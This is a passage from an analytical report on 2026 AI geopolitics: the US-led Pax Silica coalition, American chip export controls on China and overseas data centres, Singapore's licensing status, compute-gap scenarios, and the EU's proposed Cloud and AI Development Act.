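| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation |
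| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure; five working groups |

The AI Opportunity Statement shows that Washington wants light AI regulation in return, as well as minerals and factories. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports that Helberg, launching the statement on 25 June, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", though the Commerce Department was still barring every foreigner from two American models that day.

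Practical projects are at an early stage. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm from public records that any of the fund had been spent or that the department had chosen a contractor for Panama.

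The largest project has run into local opposition. The Philippine government has agreed to host an industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields in New Clark City. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against it, and tens of thousands of people have protested, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). They fear that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Helberg describes the coalition as partners combining their strengths. The Philippines would contribute land, water and power, but the people living there may see little of the benefit.

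### How the European Union joined

France held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica for more than two months. On 27 March 2026, French opposition kept the member states from authorising talks, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact colonisation.

According to Reiners, France relented after receiving informal assurances that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines. As a further safeguard, the EU's mandate says participation is "without prejudice" to its export controls and its screening of foreign investment, as quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*. The member states' ambassadors approved the mandate on 3 June, the day the Commission presented its technological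 sovereignty package.

The June order was already in force when Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he went home without even an informal one. Viola signed anyway, on 23 June. He told an audience in Washington that Europe wanted trusted cooperation and not a break with American technology, but that limits on access to models could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

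The EU therefore protected its freedom to sell but got no firm commitment on its ability to buy. Signing was still a reasonable choice, because it required little of the EU and gave it a say in the coalition's work on minerals and chip supply. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission presented the signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. Helberg's essay calling that kind of ambition backward appeared on the day of the signing.

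### The August letter

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. It warned them that they could not belong to both the American AI initiative and the rival Chinese one, launched in July. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, adding that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that members would get access to shared AI investment opportunities, and that a country would lose that access if it also joined China's framework.

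An American official defended the demand by saying that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative to promote a competing one. This argument is fair for sensitive technology, which could leak through a member with close ties to Beijing, but less convincing for a country that wants Chinese help with training courses or farming software.

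The threat was also fairly small. If the $250 million fund were divided equally among the 24 partners, each would get about $10 million, which would cover little of the cost of an AI data centre. Private and sovereign investors might add much more, but they can also invest in countries outside the coalition. Kazakhstan, the only country in both camps when the letter leaked, has critical minerals that both sides want, so Washington would lose something by expelling it.

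The best available evidence of how the partners took the warning is what they did later, and it is mixed. In November, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to coordinate against economic coercion and protect sensitive technology. This shows that the core of the coalition stayed together, but not that the letter changed any government's mind, since none of these nine was in China's camp in August. Most of the letter's 35 recipients did not sign in San Francisco, but that doesn't necessarily mean they refused. The event was a retreat for founders, and Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably follow within days.

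### Whether dependence brings loyalty

When India joined in February, Helberg told an audience in New Delhi that "we say no to weaponised dependency", as Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reported. He does not say that dependence makes allies loyal, but the August letter makes sense only if partners value American technology enough to give up a Chinese option for it. Reiners believes Washington wants loyalty to an American system while keeping the right to exploit its dominance.

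The EU's decision to sign during a cutoff is the best evidence that dependence produces cooperation. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January and want American chips for their data centres, are further evidence. But a government with no alternative may behave just like a loyal one, and observers can tell the two apart only when an alternative appears. Some American partners are trying to create one. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are looking to band together to gain bargaining power and explore other suppliers.

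Europe relies heavily on American technology, yet only 16% of Europeans polled by the European Council on Foreign Relations considered the United States a reliable ally. The German Marshall Fund's article attributes the loss of trust to tariffs and to American policy on NATO and Greenland. The poll therefore does not show that technological dependence causes distrust, but it is evidence against the idea that shared technology will hold an alliance together while its members quarrel about other things.

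Some supporters of a shared system accept this. In *The Architecture of Trust*, Kucik and Botting (2026) call for one allied system for the sake of scale, but with common standards and a contractual right to leave. They argue that customers trust a supplier when they know they can end their dependence, and that a supplier gains power over them if it makes leaving too expensive. They also reject an arrangement in which one country invents and the rest consume, because American-designed AI already relies on European industrial automation, Japanese manufacturing equipment and Korean memory. This is a better argument than Helberg's, but Washington has not offered such a system. The Pax Silica signatories promised to try to provide access, but did not promise a right to leave on fair terms or a remedy if access ends.

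### Chinese models on American chips

Even a customer that stays with American hardware might not use American AI. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick found that American-owned data centres with American chips are serving Chinese models to users around the world. A hosting company downloads an open-weight Chinese model, rents chips from a data centre and sells access to it online. At least 16 such companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes guidance for running Chinese models on its chips.

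Foreign companies that host Chinese models supply the computing power for customers abroad, which eases China's shortage of advanced chips. Chinese developers gain users and influence, and sometimes revenue. Moonshot AI, for instance, requires hosts that serve its Kimi K3 model and exceed $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access addresses Chinese companies' own use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It can slow the development of the next Chinese model, but American hosts can still serve existing models.

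The finding weakens the argument for the export package. American chips can run either American or Chinese models, so a government can buy the package of chips, cloud and models and later install a Chinese model on the same machines. Bresnick and colleagues conclude that success at one layer of the stack is undermining American goals at another.

Supporters can draw a reply from Kucik and Botting, who accept that entirely Western deployment is not feasible and that many countries will mix suppliers. They therefore want Western developers to compete by offering good, affordable open models on trusted infrastructure. A supporter could add that a Chinese model on Nvidia chips is better for Washington than the same model on Huawei chips. American companies earn money from the hardware and hosting, Huawei loses a sale, and the customer still needs American suppliers when its machines wear out.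 This reply has merit, but supporters who make it give up the claim that selling chips will spread American models. Washington could also still cut off the hardware, which is why Viola asked for a guarantee.

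## The case for guarding a compute lead over China, and the case for selling

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres outside China with few restrictions. Americans disagree about whether to stop them. Security hawks and some AI developers want to deny China as much compute as they can, while Nvidia and its political allies want to keep selling. American rules on China also determine who in Singapore or Brazil can buy chips, but partner governments have no say in this dispute.

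### A lead as time to slow down

The case for guarding the lead now rests largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, treats self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from using AI to write code, which developers have done for years, to models that build their successors with no human help, which is not yet possible but may be near.

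Amodei wants to slow this process so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. According to the summary of his essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), however, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. With a 12-month lead, American companies could spend up to 12 months on safety, but any longer delay would put a Chinese project in front. Amodei expects that project to run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if it avoided them, he writes, Beijing could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

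Export controls matter to this argument because they could lengthen the lead and so provide more time. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On that view, a chip sold to China now does more harm than the same chip sold in ten years. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and not on energy or talent. If so, denying China chips would have more effect than denying it other inputs.

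In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement and for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. A lead of several months would cover one such delay, but the delay would recur with each new model.

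Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions how a lead in AI models would become military domination. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. He also warns that a large American lead might prompt China to act against Taiwan before the lead became permanent. If it did, Asian allies would suffer much of the harm.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also weakens the argument. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distilling American models without permission. If rivals can catch up this way, a lead in chips gives the US less time than Amodei's argument requires. Chip controls would have to come with limits on access to the models, and the June order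 showed that such limits can harm allies.

Amodei's two aims for China are also in tension. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China's AI to secure a mutual slowdown. That threat is more useful if Washington is willing to relax some restrictions in return, because China has less reason to agree if the controls will stay whatever it does. Amodei might answer that both governments fear losing control of AI, which gives Beijing a reason to cooperate without any relief on chips.

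### Selling to keep a customer

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his supporters regard recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, so they see no brief window in which denying China compute is especially valuable. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American compute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, shares this position.

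China's dependence on American chips would work through software and money. A Chinese developer that can get Nvidia chips keeps writing programs for CUDA and pays Nvidia instead of Huawei. Huawei then has less to spend on its next chip and fewer users to help improve its software. In a later crisis, Washington could use the threat of a cutoff as leverage only if China still needed American chips.

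The weak point in the case for selling is that Beijing can accept the chips without becoming dependent on them. It can let its companies train models on Nvidia hardware while requiring them to give Huawei some of their business. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as already trying to forgo American chips to become more self-reliant. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Her remark is evidence of how some policymakers feel, but it doesn't establish what would have happened without the sales.

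Both companies would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia earns money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need those chips. These interests are a reason to give little weight to how confident each company sounds, but they don't make either argument wrong.

President Trump moved towards Huang's position in January 2026. Until then the Commerce Department had, by default, refused licences to sell advanced chips to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January, it began to consider applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The chips must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff. The buyer must screen its users, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries.

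The rule also caps the total computing power of each chip model shipped to China at 50% of what American customers have received of that model. Nvidia could therefore seek permission to send one H200 to China for every two that go to American users.

These conditions do not protect allies. The seller must certify that Chinese orders will not delay chips for customers in the United States, but it need not promise the same to a German or Japanese customer. In his statement to the Senate, Huang similarly said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, but he didn't say who should come next.

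Huang's argument for selling to China should also make allies uneasy. If relying on Nvidia would give the United States leverage over China, it also gives the United States leverage over allies that rely on Nvidia, such as Germany. The difference is whether the United States would use that leverage, and Huang's argument includes no assurance for allies that it wouldn't.

### How the November rule works

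The administration tightened policy in November after leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but he was back in the job by the December hearing. He says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

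On 15 November the department's export control bureau announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027.

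Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These are customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

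"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers projects far smaller than theirs.

Several details make the rule harder to evade. An owner cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several small sites, because linked data centres are counted together. Switching a data centre from local to Chinese customers can also require a licence, even if the current owner did not originally buy the chips. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them. The rule does exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

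The department's November rule takes a more conventional legal route than it took in June. The rule mostly avoids the dispute over whether remote use is an export by requiring a licence for moving the chips, with the data centre's customers as a condition. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect their next delivery of chips, but the machines they already have would keep running. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

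A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The US government cites a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption covers only the country licence, so an American company that serves Chinese customers above the threshold still needs permission.

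| Buyer and place | Data centre's customers | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Local hospitals | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Singapore | Local hospitals | No, but the supplier must report |
| American company in Singapore | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
| German company in Germany | Local hospitals | No |
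| German company in Germany | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |

The same rule formally removed most of the Biden administration's framework. The government had already dropped the framework in practice in May 2025, partly because partners objected to its tiers. The new list of five countries is much shorter, but it brings back part of what those partners disliked.

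### Singapore's place on the list

Singapore had signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch and joined the San Francisco Declaration in the same month that Washington put the country on the list. Neither commitment kept Singapore off the list or got its companies an exemption.

American officials had some grounds for concern. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, which is Singaporean, and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. Easier enforcement alone makes an exemption for American buyers convenient, because if a company has an American parent, Washington can demand records,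 impose fines and bring the parent to court.

Even so, nationality is a crude test of whether a buyer will pass chips on. A supplier needs a licence to sell chips to a Singaporean hospital group that wants them for its own scans, even if the group has no Chinese customers, while an American cloud company in Singapore can serve the same hospitals without one. Washington could instead have exempted buyers of any nationality that accepted inspections and disclosed their users, conditions much like those the January rule sets for sales to China.

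The exemption also makes American companies likely to own more of the region's compute. A local company waiting for a licence cannot promise capacity by a certain date, but an exempt American rival can, so customers in a hurry will tend to rent from the American company. More of the data centres in the country would then be under Washington's authority, which would increase the dependence that worried governments after June. Local companies may still get licences, and quick approvals would limit the damage.

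Other partners have reason to see a pattern, because the administration treated an American organisation as safer than one from a friendly country, as it did in the staged return of Mythos 5 in June. This time its concern about diversion was real, but a partner might still conclude that joining an American coalition protects it less than renting from an American company. The list could also grow, since Stan reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

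Singapore's government responded within a day, defending its own record instead of attacking the rule. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

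Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said the country wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also said that her government was talking to American officials and continuing its own investigation of Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Like Roberto Viola in June, she was asking for assured access while staying inside the American system.

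Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the US crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warned of damage to the region's reputation, though the article also described a chance to strengthen oversight. Stronger oversight might be the quickest way off the list, but the benefit to local companies depends on Washington accepting the results.

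Partners that want an exception also have to work out whom to ask, because the decision may not rest with the department in charge of a rule or the one in charge of alliances. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The State Department had no formal part in the order against Anthropic in June.

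### What each policy would do to the gap

Rhodium Group estimated how restriction and sales would affect the compute gap. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its sales scenario, Trump makes a deal with China that channels Chinese remote access through American hyperscalers. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium modelled each scenario with both strong and weak growth in China's chip production.

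| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and managed access | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |

If Chinese production did not depend on American policy, strict enforcement would preserve a larger lead. It would make the 2030 gap 17x instead of 5x if Chinese production is weak, and 5x instead of 3x if it is strong.

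Huang argues that Chinese chip production does depend on American policy. If he is entirely right, controls cause strong production and sales keep it weak. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and sales with weak production both leave the United States with a 5x lead in 2030, but strict enforcement gives it a larger lead in 2027, at 12x against 7x. On these figures, even the strongest version of Huang's claim only makes the two policies equal by 2030. His case would be stronger after 2030 if a China with its own chip industry kept catching up, but the scenarios end that year.

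Amodei cares most about the extra lead in 2027. As a rough estimate, if compute on both sides doubled every nine months, the recent global pace, China would reach a given American total about 23 months later with a 6x gap and about 32 months later with a 12x gap. Strict enforcement would therefore add about nine months. The lead in models is probably shorter, because China can concentrate its chips on a few projects and learn from American models. Even a long compute lead might not give the United States lasting power.

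The ratios also leave out an advantage of managed access. They count compute that Chinese companies rent from Amazon or Microsoft as available to China, but in a crisis Washington could order the cloud companies to close the accounts, and the gap could widen overnight. Chinese developers would still keep any models they had already trained and downloaded, so closing the accounts would not undo the main benefit China had gained. Managed access would also rely on American companies to screen their customers honestly, which is harder to assume after the Megaspeed affair.

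Both scenarios require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. Otherwise China could get chips while avoiding both the limits of strict enforcement and the dependence that sales would create. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Partners such as Singapore and Malaysia would have to do much of the work of stopping them, and the November rule has made their cooperation more important and possibly harder to secure.

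Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably stay between the two policies, because influence in the White House keeps changing and Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Beijing, meanwhile, will continue to build its own industry. Congress is pushing for restriction. Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Trump, however, publicly supports Huang and called him twice while Huang was away from Nvidia.

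Existing data centre operators abroad face a deadline less than a month after comments on the rule close, so some may have to choose between their Chinese customers and their future chip supply before they know Washington's final terms.

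## The case for allies owning their own computing

Governments with no say in American export rules can still decide who owns the computers they depend on. EuroStack, a campaign by European companies and economists, wants Europe to build and buy its own version of each layer of the AI stack. Cristina Caffarra, one of its leaders, also rejects bargaining with Washington over access. Officials in Brussels share much of EuroStack's analysis but propose less. The European Parliament called for stronger technological sovereignty on 22 January 2026, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) records. The Commission proposed a law on cloud services on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic.

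### Why renting may not be enough

Allies should own their own computing, the argument goes, because so much now runs on rented computers. A country can go a month without most imports, but a hospital or an army cannot go that long without its records and communications. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) therefore treats computing infrastructure as a strategic resource.

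A contract can normally protect a customer against a bad supplier, but it gives little protection when the law requires the supplier to stop a service. A contract with Microsoft, for example, does not bind the US government. In June, Anthropic switched off its models even though it objected to the order. A ministry can therefore be exposed even if it trusts its American supplier completely. On this view, it needs a supplier that Washington cannot give orders to, which means a European-owned one.

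Waiting also makes it harder for customers to leave the cloud they rent, and their payments help the supplier build its next services. According to the European Commission, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three companies from outside the EU now hold more than 70%. If European suppliers close for lack of customers, a government that decides to leave its foreign provider in 2032 may have no European one to switch to. Supporters of ownership therefore see the extra cost of buying European as insurance. European governments made a similar choice when they paid for their own Galileo navigation satellites even though the American GPS signal was free.

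After June, it is hard to dispute that contracts give weak protection. The evidence that dependence becomes harder to reverse over time is more mixed. The European share of the market has been flat since 2022, so by this measure dependence stopped deepening just as AI took off. But the market has grown quickly, so there are now many more systems to move even though the share is flat.

### How far Europe's armed forces rely on American clouds

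A 2026 study by the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, covered defence bodies in the 27 EU countries and Britain. Desmarais reports in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* that 23 of the 28 countries appear to rely on American technology. The institute rated 16 at high risk of a kill switch, including Germany, Poland and Britain, because they use American cloud companies directly. It rated seven at medium risk, including France and the Netherlands, because a European contractor built their systems on American technology. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden published too little to judge, and only Austria seemed largely independent.

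The researchers searched public notices for contracts worth more than €143,000 and checked defence websites for words such as "cloud", "Microsoft" and "Oracle". These searches can identify suppliers, but often not what the armed forces use them for. A ministry that runs its payroll on Microsoft's cloud could get the same rating as one that plans air operations on it, so "high risk" may overstate what some forces would lose. The researchers call their count conservative because many contracts are classified, so the study probably understates how widely European forces use American technology.

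The study also uses "kill switch" for two different dangers. Washington might demand data held by an American company, or it might stop the company from serving a customer. An air-gapped system, which has no physical connection to the provider's global network, offers some protection against both, but it still needs updates and maintenance from the American supplier. Tobias Bacherle, one of the researchers, cited a Swedish estimate that the software would work for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences expired. A ministry could save its most urgent files in that time, but it could hardly move a whole defence system.

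Cori Crider, the institute's director, says the risk is no longer theoretical. She says Microsoft blocked the accounts of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in 2025 after President Trump imposed sanctions. That case is good evidence that sanctions can reach an individual official through a software supplier, but weaker evidence that Washington would disable an ally's army. Desmarais mentions no case in which an ally's armed forces lost access to their cloud services.

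### What the proposed cloud law would require

The Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission's main response, would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and tell public bodies which levels they may buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list the conditions, of which these matter most for dependence:

| Level | Foreign ownership | Foreign law | Staff and software |
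|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, if the provider is established in the EU | No home-country law may force the provider to report unexploited software flaws to its government | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards |
| 2 | Allowed, if the provider is established in the EU | The provider must show that a foreign state cannot reach customer data, disrupt the service or impose its sanctions through it | Staff in the EU; a plan for replacing foreign software if supply stops |
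| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Owners from approved countries must meet the Level 2 tests | Staff must be EU citizens |
| 4 | Not allowed | No exception for approved countries | Staff must be EU citizens; no foreign control over how the software develops |

Providers would assess themselves for Level 1. The higher levels would need an independent audit, with a review every year.

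An American company could in principle reach Level 2, but it would have to show that Washington could not disrupt the service through the parent company. Because no American parent can credibly promise to disobey its own government, it could only try to show that it would be unable to obey, for instance because a separate European subsidiary held the encryption keys and code and employed the staff. The Irish law firm William Fry observes in its commentary *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* that a provider's chances depend more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

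Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe that keep data there. Crider calls this "sovereign-washing", because sanctions would stop the companies from updating the software.

The exception at Level 3 is narrow. An approved country must have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. It must also open its public contracts to European cloud companies. After the June order, the United States would struggle to qualify. But the test covers any such power a government has, even one it is unlikely to use, and most governments have some power to impose sanctions. Read literally, the text might also exclude Britain, Canada and Japan.

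*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, proposes that the EU instead judge whether a provider's home government is likely to use the provider against Europe, and whether the provider could resist. This test would be fairer to Canada. It would also require the Commission to announce whether it trusts Washington, which the present wording lets it avoid.

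The annexes exclude hardware from all four levels, so a data centre full of Nvidia chips could host a Level 4 service. The omission is probably unavoidable, since Europe makes no comparable chip in quantity, but it means that even the highest level does not amount to independence from the United States.

### Who would have to comply

The act would bind EU institutions and member states' public bodies, with Level 1 as the default. Each government would assess which of its activities matter for public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health. Bodies carrying out those activities would have to buy Level 2, 3 or 4. ICLE cites a Commission estimate that Levels 3 and 4 would cover only about 10% of public-sector uses. A body that had to change provider because of an assessment would have at most 12 months to move.

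A public body could still buy an unapproved service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions could matter a great deal for frontier AI, where an American model will often be the only adequate option.

Private companies could assess their risks voluntarily, and the Commission could later make assessments compulsory in critical sectors. It could also overrule a government that chose too low a level. ICLE expects these powers, and lobbying by European providers who want a protected market, to push more and more work into the top levels. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) predict that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because of the public-order test, which they criticise. Both outcomes are possible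 because much depends on how national governments classify their own work.

The act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that Parliament presented a report on the bill on 11 November. A week later, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service (EPRS), still listed it as legislation in progress.

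Before the proposal was published, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative second opinion. It later let the proposal proceed, but asked officials to show the cost of moving to new providers in their summary table (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*). This was a serious gap because the law could require a ministry to move within a year.

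EPRS finds that opponents of the EU Cloud and AI Development Act come mostly from outside the EU. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains mainly that the act is discriminatory and risks severely fragmenting the market (Peters, 2026). Connect Europe (2026), a telecoms association whose members could sell the services the act favours, supports it but wants the sovereignty rules to be "ambitious but proportionate".

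### What the planned spending would buy

"Buy European" rules help only if European computing exists. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These large computing centres are meant to give European businesses and researchers access to advanced chips. Later that month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

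Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At those prices, and at $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts in total, with nearly two-thirds of the money going to Nvidia. The seven gigafactories would be useful to European companies and universities, but they would average only about 90 megawatts each.

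The 15% goal is far more ambitious. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute now, so it would have to triple its share while the world total grows. If that total kept doubling every nine months, it would be about 40 times larger in four years, and Europe would need about 120 times its present capacity. That pace may not last, but even if the world total doubled only every two years, Europe would need 12 times what it has now.

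The Commission's cloud act aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the cost at about €200 billion, mostly private money. This goal is not directly comparable with the 15% goal, because the act also counts ordinary data centres and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Even so, tripling capacity would leave Europe far below 15% if AI compute elsewhere keeps growing at roughly its recent rate.

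Europe could also gain capacity without owning more of it. Under the act, a data centre project must meet two of five criteria to count as "strategic", and none of them concerns ownership. Member states would also set up zones with faster permits, but Connect Europe warns that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects there. If Amazon and Microsoft built most of the new sites, Europe could meet its capacity target and still rent from the same suppliers.

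A large state can afford to train a frontier model at least once. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that trend continued, a run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost $14 billion in 2030. These figures include only the share of the hardware's cost that matches its use in each run, so buying the cluster costs much more. One government might pay for the first run, but staying at the frontier would require money from many governments or from customers around the world.

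Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of computing than European debates suggest. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, which costs about €880 million at €100 per megawatt-hour and €440 million at half that price. Nvidia's $35 billion share of the site's cost, spread over five years, is $7 billion a year, so the extra €440 million for expensive power adds several per cent to the total bill.

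Getting connected to the grid is harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes about 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States. At the recent rate, the world's AI compute would double twice in that time. The act would limit permit procedures in the special zones to 12 months, but ICLE points out that this limit excludes environmental review and grid connection, the steps that most often delay projects.

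The funding is also uncertain. In its opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the EU's economic and social advisory committee (EESC) supports the act's aim but wants its funding "secured rather than assumed".

### What a European-owned data centre protects against

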